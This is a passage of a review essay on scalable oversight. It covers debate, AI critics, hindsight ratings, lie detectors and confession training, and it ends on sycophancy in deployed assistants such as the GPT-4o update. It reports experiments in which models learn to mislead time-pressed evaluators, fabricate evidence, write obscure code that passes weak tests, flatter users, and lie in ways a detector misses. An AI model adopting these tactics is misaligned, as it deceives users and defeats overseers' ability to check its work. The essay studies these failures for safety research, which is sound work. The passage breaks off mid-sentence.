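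This result is awkward for bias explanations, which normally include both reasoning and a conclusion. In the medical example, a model could instead show only the number of ill people, the number of healthy people and the two error rates, and let the rater work out the risk. That would make it harder to mislead the rater, but a rater who confuses the two percentages might still vote for 90%.

Quotations also have a safeguard that explanations lack. The system guaranteed that each quotation appeared on the web page, so the assistant could choose misleading evidence but couldn't invent it. The assistant's mistakes were unintentional, however. A model trained to win approval might learn to select genuine quotations that support a false answer, and this experiment doesn't show how well raters would cope with that.

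Earlier experiments found the same trade-off. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023), Chenglei Si and colleagues found that people checking facts relied too much on a model's explanations when the explanations were wrong. Explaining both sides reduced this overreliance, but Jain and colleagues note that it also made people less willing to accept correct advice.

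### When raters get better

When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, people working alone were right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%. On the sentences where the assistant was least confident, search results and quotations, which had helped earlier, no longer made a significant difference. The version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores now made raters significantly less accurate.

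The likely reason is that practised raters could find the useful evidence themselves, so the assistant helped them less but could still mislead them. A developer who tested bias explanations on new raters might therefore see a benefit that disappeared as those raters gained experience. Practice may also be an alternative to explanations, since raters improved more with practice than with most of the assistance. But people can practise fact-checking with a search engine, whereas raters may not notice a false belief they share, however many answers they judge.

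Help also does little for raters who can't tell when it is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a follow-up with Jain as lead author, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On questions where the model was least confident, human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. The improvement was 17.4 points where the model was right and a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Seeing two answers didn't mislead people, but most of the gain came from accepting the model's correct suggestions rather than catching its mistakes.

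Raters can also notice a mistake without changing their rating. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos, and an experiment in which experts reviewed its ratings, some of which contained planted errors. The experts flagged 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. But they changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, hardly more often than the 17% of cases where the AI was correct. Reward depends on the rating, so doubts that don't change the rating would have no effect on training.

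Results are better where the assistant is much more accurate than the people it helps. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) covers legal cases in which one party hasn't responded. Reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from the mistakes they accepted. However, the assistant outperformed unaided reviewers on every legal requirement it checked, so deferring to it was usually a good policy. Deferring to an equally knowledgeable but deceptive model would produce much worse results.

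### When the rater is a model

Developers also use AI models as raters, because models are cheaper and faster than people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether weaker models could recognise correct answers from stronger ones. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, whose answers a computer can check. In one condition, the stronger model gave an answer and defended it. In the other, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree.

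The critic helped in three of the five model pairings. In those three, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often without rejecting many more correct ones, which is the effect a good critique should have. For example, the critic could give an input on which a program failed, and the judge could work through it.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked much less once it had a critique, summarising the criticism as another opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic needs to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge needs to check the critic's claims. They treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings, but it fits the human experiments well.

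Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. This is encouraging for bias explanations, which would usually be a single message. Longer exchanges may matter more for a weaker judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) weakened a model judge by preventing it from reasoning before its verdict, and an extra turn of debate then helped it stay accurate during training.

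When models judged the debates about science and technology, Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall wasn't significant. When the researchers instructed models to adopt a false belief about the topic, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. A model that ignores a good argument in this second test may be following its instructions, so the test is weak evidence about models with real mistaken beliefs.

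Model judges can also be much too easy to persuade. Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024), in *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, asked GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2 to judge answers to exam questions after reading explanations supporting the wrong verdict. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from nearly 70% to 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A bare statement that the answer was right or wrong fooled it much less often, so the reasons mattered. These models are now old. The experiment also included no honest explanations, so we can't tell whether true ones would have been more persuasive.

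### Showing the judge a more honest answer

Developers could show the rater a better answer instead of explaining what is wrong with the original. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) call their version of this JUSSA. They had a small model, Gemma 2 2B, write answers, sometimes instructing it to manipulate the user. They then altered the model's internal activity with a *steering vector*, a fixed adjustment fitted on one example to make honest answers more likely. The altered model wrote a second answer, which the judge saw while scoring the original.

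The researchers measured how reliably a judge gave manipulative answers higher manipulation scores than ordinary ones. On this measure, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. With the alternative, GPT-4.1's average across nine kinds of manipulation rose from 0.893 to 0.946, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's rose from 0.859 to 0.929. Human raters broadly agreed that the manipulative answers were worse, though they often disagreed about individual cases. The researchers dropped four other kinds because the ordinary answers often showed the same fault or the difference was too subtle.

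Almost all the improvement came from pairs of answers that the judge had previously ordered incorrectly. Some of it would have appeared without help, since a judge that makes occasional random mistakes will usually do better on a second attempt at the pairs it got wrong. But GPT-4.1 also improved slightly on the pairs it had already ordered correctly, which a second attempt alone wouldn't explain.

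The alternatives didn't help every judge. The score of the weakest, GPT-4.1 nano, fell from 0.813 to 0.730 for recognising manipulation. On a test of flattering comments about poems, nano improved from 0.709 to 0.848, while the full GPT-4.1 fell from 0.957 to 0.907. Eshuijs and colleagues think a judge benefits if it is capable enough to use the comparison and the task isn't already easy for it.

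The alternative is attractive for the proposal because it doesn't depend on whether the first model corrects the rater. Developers produce it by changing the model internally, and nobody rewards it for being persuasive. But the judge must still prefer the honest answer after seeing it. In the medical example, that would just be the 9% answer, which most raters had already rejected when it came without an explanation.

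### Earlier critics and debaters

OpenAI researchers had tried AI critiques before most of these experiments. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues trained GPT-3-generation models to criticise summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their answers were also harder to criticise. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), by Nat McAleese and colleagues, describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in code. It did better than individual people, but Jain and colleagues note that people working with it didn't outperform CriticGPT alone.

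Elasky and colleagues point out that both kinds of critic sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. A good program could lose votes over an invented bug, just as the 9% answer could lose votes over a false accusation of bias. Testing critiques only on flawed answers would miss this, because any criticism of a bad answer tends to push the rater in the right direction.

Early experiments on whether debate helps had mixed results. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave judges arguments, written by other people, for two possible answers to hard reading questions. Reading the arguments didn't make the judges more accurate. Adding a round of counterarguments in a second experiment that year didn't help either.

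Debate worked better when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters and found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used models, including GPT-4 Turbo, as the debaters. Debate helped both human judges and weaker models acting as judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further.

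The setup of these debates may explain that last finding, which seems to contradict the worry that persuasive models will make raters worse. Debaters could quote the passage, and judges could see which quotations were genuine, so better debaters could find better evidence and an opponent could respond to anything misleading. The judges also lacked information that the debaters could supply, whereas a rater who confuses two percentages already has the information and draws the wrong conclusion from it.

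In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and with letting the judge answer alone, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and several weaker models as judges. Debate generally beat consultancy. But on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate didn't consistently beat the judge answering alone.

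### What accuracy leaves out

Almost all of these experiments measure how often judges reach the right answer. The effect of training depends instead on whether a model would gain more by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, show the difference with a judge who believes whatever a model says. This judge will be very accurate if the model happens to be honest. In their tests with school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. But a judge who believes everything would have rewarded a lie just as much, so training would give the model no reason to remain honest.

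They propose measuring the *agent score difference*. Suppose a judge gives an answer probability *p*(true) when a model argues for the true answer, and gives the false answer probability *p*(false) when the model argues for that instead. Then:

agent score difference = ln *p*(true) − ln *p*(false)

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about +0.29, so the incentive favors honesty. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. If the judge hears both sides at once and the debaters are equally able, the probabilities do add up to 1, and the formula becomes ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This has the same form as the reward gap for a vote between two answers. Judge accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to the incentive in debate, if researchers examine it separately for each question.

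Consultancy shows why averages can mislead. In an invented example, researchers have a model argue for the truth half of the time and for a falsehood the other half. Raters can check a true explanation on 80 questions but not on 20 others.

| Questions | Explanation | Raters who accept the true answer | Raters who accept the false answer | Accuracy | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
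| 80 checkable | No | 50% | 70% | 40% | −0.34 |
| 80 checkable | Yes | 90% | 60% | 65% | +0.41 |
| 20 uncheckable | No | 30% | 80% | 25% | −0.98 |
| 20 uncheckable | Yes | 60% | 85% | 37.5% | −0.35 |

Explanations raise accuracy on both kinds of question, and overall accuracy rises from 37% to 59.5%. On the 20 uncheckable questions, twice as many raters accept the truth as before. But a model still does better on those questions by arguing for the falsehood, and it will learn to do so if it can recognise them. The average agent score difference after explanations is also positive, at about +0.25, so the problem doesn't show up in that average either. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend that future work look at the worst cases as well as the average.

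They also ran a small test on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and three other models arguing. They used a version of the measure that runs from −2 to 2.

| Procedure | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge decides alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Judge questions a consultant | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Models had no more reason to be honest when the judge read a single argument, the setup most like explaining a bias inside an answer, than when the judge decided alone. Letting the judge ask questions made the incentive to be honest much weaker. Debate was slightly better than no help, but this judge already found most of the right answers, so the test is weak evidence about questions that raters tend to get wrong.

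The COVID-19 experiment allows a similar calculation for people, using shares of votes in place of probabilities. Rahman and colleagues' results imply that judges ended up agreeing with truthful consultants in about 84% of sessions and with deceptive ones in about 63%. The difference between the natural logarithms of these shares is +0.29. Before judges heard from a consultant, 61.4% of their judgements were right and 38.6% were wrong, which gives +0.46. Consultancy therefore gave models less reason to be honest than rewarding whatever the judges already believed. The same calculation gives +0.85 after debate.

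The results for judges who started out wrong are less favourable. Truthful consultants changed these judges' minds in 74.7% of 83 sessions. Deceptive consultants, who only had to defend the judges' existing mistake, kept their agreement in 81.1% of 90 sessions. With so few sessions, we can't be confident that deception was more successful. Before the conversation, all of these judges would have voted for a false answer. Honest arguments therefore removed most of the false answer's advantage, but they didn't clearly make honesty the better strategy.

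## Training experiments with raters who can be fooled

A judge's accuracy isn't enough to predict what a model would learn from the judge's verdicts, so some researchers have trained models on flawed judgements to find out.

### Flattery in the votes

Raters' votes give an early indication of what a model will learn from them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) analysed votes that the AI company Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. They were looking for *sycophancy*, telling people what they believe or want to hear at the expense of accuracy. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as whether an answer was polite, truthful or in line with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the preferred answer from these labels. It picked the preferred answer in 71.3% of new pairs,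 about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most influential features, and truthfulness also helped. Training can greatly amplify a six-point advantage. If two answers are otherwise identical and the one that agrees with the user gets 56% of the votes, the difference in reward is 0.24. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier calculations, training would multiply the odds that the model gives the agreeable answer rather than the other by about 11. A false answer that agrees with the user would gain less, because truthfulness also wins votes.

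*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines three sets of votes, including Anthropic's, with a grader that considers whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more agreeable on average, but ties were common, and the largest advantages for agreement often appeared where agreeing was appropriate and so wasn't flattery. The pressure to flatter seems to be concentrated in certain subjects and kinds of claim, so a model would gain most by learning where it applies.

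### Correcting a misconception

Sharma and colleagues also compared corrections with and without an explanation, so their experiment is the closest to the original proposal. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, they wrote or generated three replies to a user who stated it.

- A bare correction told the user that the claim didn't seem right.
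- An explained correction also showed why the user was wrong. For the sun, it said that the atmosphere scatters blue light, so the sun only looks yellow from the ground.
- A sycophantic reply agreed with the user and argued for the misconception. For the sun, it said that most people believe in a white sun because of NASA photographs, whose cameras have filters that change the colour.

The explained correction is almost a bias explanation, since it identifies what misleads people. The sycophantic reply gives a false bias explanation, inventing a reason why everyone else is mistaken. The researchers also made the sycophantic replies hard to beat by generating 4,096 for each misconception and keeping the one a reward model scored highest.

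They then scored the replies with the reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time. It ranked the sycophantic reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually ranked it above the sycophantic reply, but in the hardest group of misconceptions the sycophantic reply still ranked higher 45% of the time.

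This is good evidence that explanations can matter, but it probably exaggerates their effect. The bare correction to the sun question didn't give the right answer, and the explained corrections contained much more information. A reward model may score informative replies higher whether or not they identify an error.

Sharma and colleagues had crowd workers make the same comparison between explained corrections and sycophantic replies, without letting them look anything up. The workers tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were judging other people's misconceptions, which is easier than giving up their own.

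The researchers then tested what would happen if a developer used this reward model to select answers. They told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 replies to each misconception, and kept the highest-scoring one. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies were still sycophantic. An ideal reward model that always scored truthful replies higher would have cut this to about 25%, because roughly three-quarters of these misconceptions had at least one truthful reply to choose from.

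Some kinds of sycophancy became more common during the training that produced Claude 2. The model gave warmer feedback on arguments the user liked, and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But the model was already sycophantic before this stage began, so raters' votes weren't the only cause. In a separate test, using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced how often the chosen answer repeated a user's mistake. The researchers also reduced sycophancy by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation the reward model scored. The reward model apparently contained some information about what was true that it didn't normally use.

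### Evaluators in a hurry

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on flawed rewards and then had people judge the results. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The reward came from one of two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and the other to general chat preferences. In the programming task, the model wrote a short program and earned the reward if the program passed the two simplest available tests. The researchers chose this reward to imitate human checking, since evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark had 34.

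The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronics. The readers had 3 minutes to judge each answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and the students had 10 minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval after training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
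|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely became more correct. When the reward came from judgements of arguments, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance. Evaluators put in no less effort after the model was trained. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

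Both the original and the trained reading models made up evidence, but the trained model's made-up evidence was more convincing and its arguments were more consistent. In programming, the trained model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but had an error that was easy to spot.

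Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models got better at the tasks, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the other models learned to mislead because their reward was flawed, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

### A reading test without the text

Other researchers later examined the reading experiment's code and found that it cut each story to a small fraction of its length before giving it to the model in training. They estimated that the remaining text contained too little information to settle the question about 88% of the time. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. The model in training could therefore rarely determine the right answer, and the reward model could never check it, so almost the only way to raise the score was to make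 the argument more persuasive.

The critics re-ran the version that used general chat preferences. With the original code, they also found that the reward went up and accuracy didn't. They then switched to a newer model with room for the full story, gave both models that story, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer seemed to exploit the reward model. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, as it had with the original code. The newer model or the new instructions must therefore explain part of the difference.

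The original team replied that they had deliberately given the reward model too little information, because people with a few minutes can't check a long article either. They added that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that they had neither told the model to deceive anyone nor directly rewarded deception. The critics pointed out that the paper never mentions the missing text.

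The reply is reasonable about the reward model, but it doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that had to answer. The honest answer would usually have been "I can't tell from this extract", but the task required the model to pick an option and defend it. The reading results are therefore good evidence about training when a model can't give the honest answer, but they don't show that a model which knows the answer would learn to hide it.

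The programming results hold up better. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged tangled code. But most descriptions were complete, the reward came from running the program, and a correct program would always have earned it. The model still learned to pass the simple tests and not the rest. The critics didn't re-run this task or repeat either human study, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these models also stands.

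The corrected reading experiment is mildly encouraging for bias explanations. Training made the answers more accurate once the model had the information it needed to be right and the reward model had the text to check the answers against. The reward model was still scoring arguments, so training could have made them only more persuasive. But no people judged the answers, and the experiment didn't give the reward model any false beliefs that the text couldn't correct.

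### Rewarding arguments that can be checked

Developers could also reward arguments for being easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with mathematics problems. They repeatedly trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained a larger model in two roles. They rewarded the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. Each round gave the verifier more practice at recognising the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions.

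During training, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, which suggests that writing for a small model can make arguments clearer to humans. But they became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's solutions.

The reward gap depends on both of these changes, so honesty may be rewarded more or less than before. The verifier improved because it learned from the sneaky solutions together with the correct answers, whereas the human checkers had no such training. Developers might get more benefit by training raters the same way, showing them deceptive explanations and then telling them which ones fooled them.

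The game also depends on gold labels, or known correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues knew the solutions, so they could reward the helpful prover for being right. The original proposal is for questions where developers have only the raters' votes. A verifier trained on questions with known answers might still work on these, but the training questions were in mathematics, where the steps are unusually clear to check.

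In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained language models to debate against copies of themselves. The judges, also language models, answered questions about long texts. They answered more accurately when the debaters had been trained harder to win. The researchers found no such improvement when they trained models for consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. Debate training seems to have encouraged stronger and more informative arguments, perhaps because an opponent can expose a weak one.

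This supports the idea that competition can make a model's persuasive skill help the judge. Explaining a rater's bias inside an ordinary answer is more like consultancy, where extra training didn't help the judge. Training a model to win debates also doesn't make it honest, because one of the two copies always defends the wrong answer. It does improve the judge's verdicts, which developers could use to reward answers elsewhere.

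None of these experiments trained a model to explain the rater's own mistake. Sharma and colleagues came closest, but they only scored and selected replies. Researchers could test this directly by recruiting raters who confuse the two percentages in the medical example and training a model on their votes, leaving it free to use explanations to defend either figure. They would then check how often the trained model answered 9%. They could then repeat the training with raters who hold a false belief that is harder to correct by counting.

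### Ratings with hindsight

A rater who can't judge an answer may be able to judge what happens after someone acts on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting ratings only after the rater has seen a simulation of the consequences. In their main example, a shopping assistant has information about the features of three products, and the customer has to ask about them. In ordinary training, the customer rates the conversation straight away, so the assistant can get a higher rating by describing a product as better than it is. With hindsight simulation, the customer chooses a product, learns from the simulation whether it meets their requirement, and only then rates the assistant.

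Language models played the customers and raters during training. The researchers measured the customer's real benefit on a scale where buying nothing scores 0 and buying something unsuitable scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product was $800 scores 0.8.

When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the real benefit fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, it told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the three models were 8K, when none was. When it was trained on ratings given with hindsight, both satisfaction and benefit rose, and it admitted that no model had the feature. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and course advice, and the assistant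 trained with hindsight also did better in an online study with real people. Hindsight training on shopping alone also improved its scores on general tests of truthfulness.

This method removes the part of the reward gap that comes from misleading raters about the future. The simulator works out the result of a purchase without seeing what the assistant said about the product, so exaggeration can't improve the result that the rater sees. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the assistant still has no incentive to cause them.

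But the mistakes can be systematic without anyone intending them. If a simulator shared the raters' error about the medical test, it would show nearly everyone with a positive result falling ill, and the 90% answer would look correct. An accurate simulator would show that about 91 of every 100 people with a positive result are healthy. Raters who voted by these outcomes would prefer the 9% answer to the 90% answer about 91% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about +2.3. Nobody would have to explain false alarms to them.

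The same raters might prefer "You are certainly healthy" to "Your risk is about 9 in 100", since the first answer would seem better in the 91 cases in which the patient is healthy. Judging answers by single outcomes rewards those that turn out well, even if they misstate the risk. To recognize an honest report of risk, raters would need to see many outcomes together, which would be very similar to seeing the count in the bias explanation.

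Hindsight also helps only when people can recognise the consequences. A shopper can tell whether a television is 8K, but nobody watching the vault would ever see that the diamond was a fake. A simulator could reveal the theft only if it reported the information it had about the diamond, and getting a model to do that is the problem Christiano and colleagues were trying to solve.

### Lie detectors for labellers

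Researchers can sometimes recognise a lie from a model's internal activity, even when the text looks convincing. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a labelling method based on this, which they call SOLiD. Expensive labellers who can recognise lies label 5% of the examples, and developers train a lie detector on those labels. Cheap labellers then judge the remaining answers, except those the detector flags, which go to the expensive labellers.

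The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one question, a company's finance chief asks an assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The assistant's records mention that the company's app recommended unsuitable content to children, but the deceptive answer denies that anything happened. The researchers simulated the labellers with a fixed rule that gave 2 points to a lie the detector missed, 1 point to the truth, and −1 point to a lie it caught. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability of preference, a missed lie beats the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie about 12%.

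| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| Model tries new answers | 95% | 8% |
| Model tries new answers | 57% | 93% |
| Model learns from fixed pairs | 82% | 15% |

The second row is the most informative. If a model couldn't predict which lies the detector would catch, the truth would win most votes once the detector caught more than about 38% of lies. With a detector that caught 57%, the truth would have won about 62% of votes against a randomly chosen lie. The trained model still lied in 93% of its answers, and almost all its answers scored below the detector's threshold, so it must have learned to tell the kinds of lie the detector missed. This is an experimental case of the earlier example, in which a model whose explanations worked on 95% of questions could still learn to deceive on the others.

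Cundy and Gleave identified three conditions that favoured honesty:

- A detector that catches most lies. When the model could try new answers, it became overwhelmingly deceptive once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies.
- Less room to explore. Models that learned only from fixed pairs of answers lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors, probably because they couldn't try out lies and see which ones worked.
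- A strong penalty for drifting from an honest starting model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, raising β brought deception close to zero. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed.

A more accurate reward model generally made things worse. We should expect this if some lies score higher than the truth, because a better reward model makes training more likely to produce those lies. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the highest-scoring strategy under their scheme is still to lie without getting caught.

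Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. With a detector that caught 99% of lies during labelling, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. The researchers counted undetected lies with a fixed, very demanding threshold, so some of these could have set off the detector used in training. Larger models were more honest before reinforcement learning began, and the improvement wasn't due to better rewards. With less sensitive detectors, the reward models of larger systems favoured undetected lies more strongly.

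The detectors worked less well on unfamiliar material. Some detectors trained on a different dataset flagged more than 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies. A detector trained on text by other models flagged more than half of one smaller model's truthful answers. Under the basic scheme, a false alarm only wastes an expensive labeller's time. A cheaper version penalises every flagged answer without review, including truthful ones. Surprisingly, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that this did not make the trained models more deceptive, even with many false alarms.

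For the medical question, a flag on the 90% answer could send it to a statistician, whose vote would reverse the sign of the gap. Cundy and Gleave note that developers could instead show the flag to ordinary labellers, who would then judge the flagged answers as well as the rest. A bias explanation might work well alongside the flag, which would give raters a reason to redo the count before trusting their first guess. But if the people who label the detector's training examples share the false belief, they will teach it to flag the 9% answer, so the detector can correct a bias only if enough of its training labels are already correct.

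The detector also has to detect the kind of deception the model uses. Both sets of experiments used falsehoods that the preceding conversation contradicted, but a trained model may mislead by omission. In one example from the larger models, an activist asked how well prepared her protest was. The assistant had information that her personal data had leaked to the company she was protesting against, but it talked about police patrols and counter-protesters instead. The detector gave this answer almost the lowest possible score for deception. Wen and colleagues tried a different detection method, which had worked almost perfectly on a model with a deliberately planted fault, but it did little better than chance on the misleading programs in their own experiment.

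### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI researchers describe another approach in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After a model answers, they ask it for a second message, the confession, about any way it broke its instructions or misled the user. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and the score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore admit it without losing the reward it got by cheating. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 this way and found that it often admitted faults its answer had concealed, though training improved this only modestly.

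Confessions don't change the reward gap for the answer, so a model trained on the votes of mistaken raters would still answer 90%. The method adds a second reward gap, between an honest confession and a false one, and is meant to make that gap positive. If it succeeds, the confession could include the correct risk, about 9%, and disclose that the answer followed a common mistake. Developers could then warn the user or find out which of their ratings are wrong.

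The judge of the confession can be mistaken too. A judge who also believes the 90% figure would mark that confession as false, and the model would learn to deny having misled anyone. A model may also be unable to confess a habit it doesn't recognise in itself. And developers will be tempted to use confessions to lower the scores of the answers they expose. If they do, a model that admits a lie will lose the reward the lie earned, so it will again have a reason to hide the lie in both messages.

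## What users and raters reward in deployed assistants

Users of a deployed assistant judge answers to their own questions, whereas raters in most of the training experiments judged answers to someone else's. The person rating a correction is therefore often the one who made the mistake. Developers can instruct and check the raters they hire, but they have little control over which users give feedback or why.

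### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and explained the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering things like whether an answer is correct, safe, helpful and popular with users. Its developers decide how much each signal counts. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

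A modest change in the weight given to users' clicks can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while users' clicks score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer's advantage is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5, or +0.14. If they make up 40%, it is −0.02. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the honest answer over the flattering one by about 4 in the first case and reduce them slightly in the second, even though the scores are the same in both.

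Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which put prepared questions to the model, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their clicks, choices between answers and usage. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users approved of it, and later called this the wrong decision.

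Approval favoured the version that the company later considered worse, both in training and in the trial. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because a model that has learned to please users will also do well in a test of whether users are pleased. Only the expert testers, who weren't measuring approval, noticed anything wrong.

We can't tell how much of the change came from the clicks. The first post says OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second says changes to memory and to the training data may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI released them all together, and neither post gives any figures. User feedback also helped expose the problem, since it was among the signals OpenAI monitored over the following two days.

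Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are a poor sample of users' opinions, because most people can move on without clicking. Suppose an assistant corrects 1,000 users, of whom 700 are pleased and 300 are annoyed. If 2% of the pleased users and 10% of the annoyed ones click, the developer receives 14 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. The correction would look unpopular even though most users welcomed it. Flattery would look more popular than it is if people who feel good about a conversation are more likely to click.

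### Advice for people in the wrong

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning people to a flattering or an unflattering assistant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,405 Americans in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three experiments, the first and third already released in 2025. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being the person a Reddit community had judged at fault in a conflict, then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with one of the two kinds of assistant.

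People rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming assistant more, and in the live conversations they were 13% more willing to return to it. Their judgement moved in the direction they had presumably hoped for:

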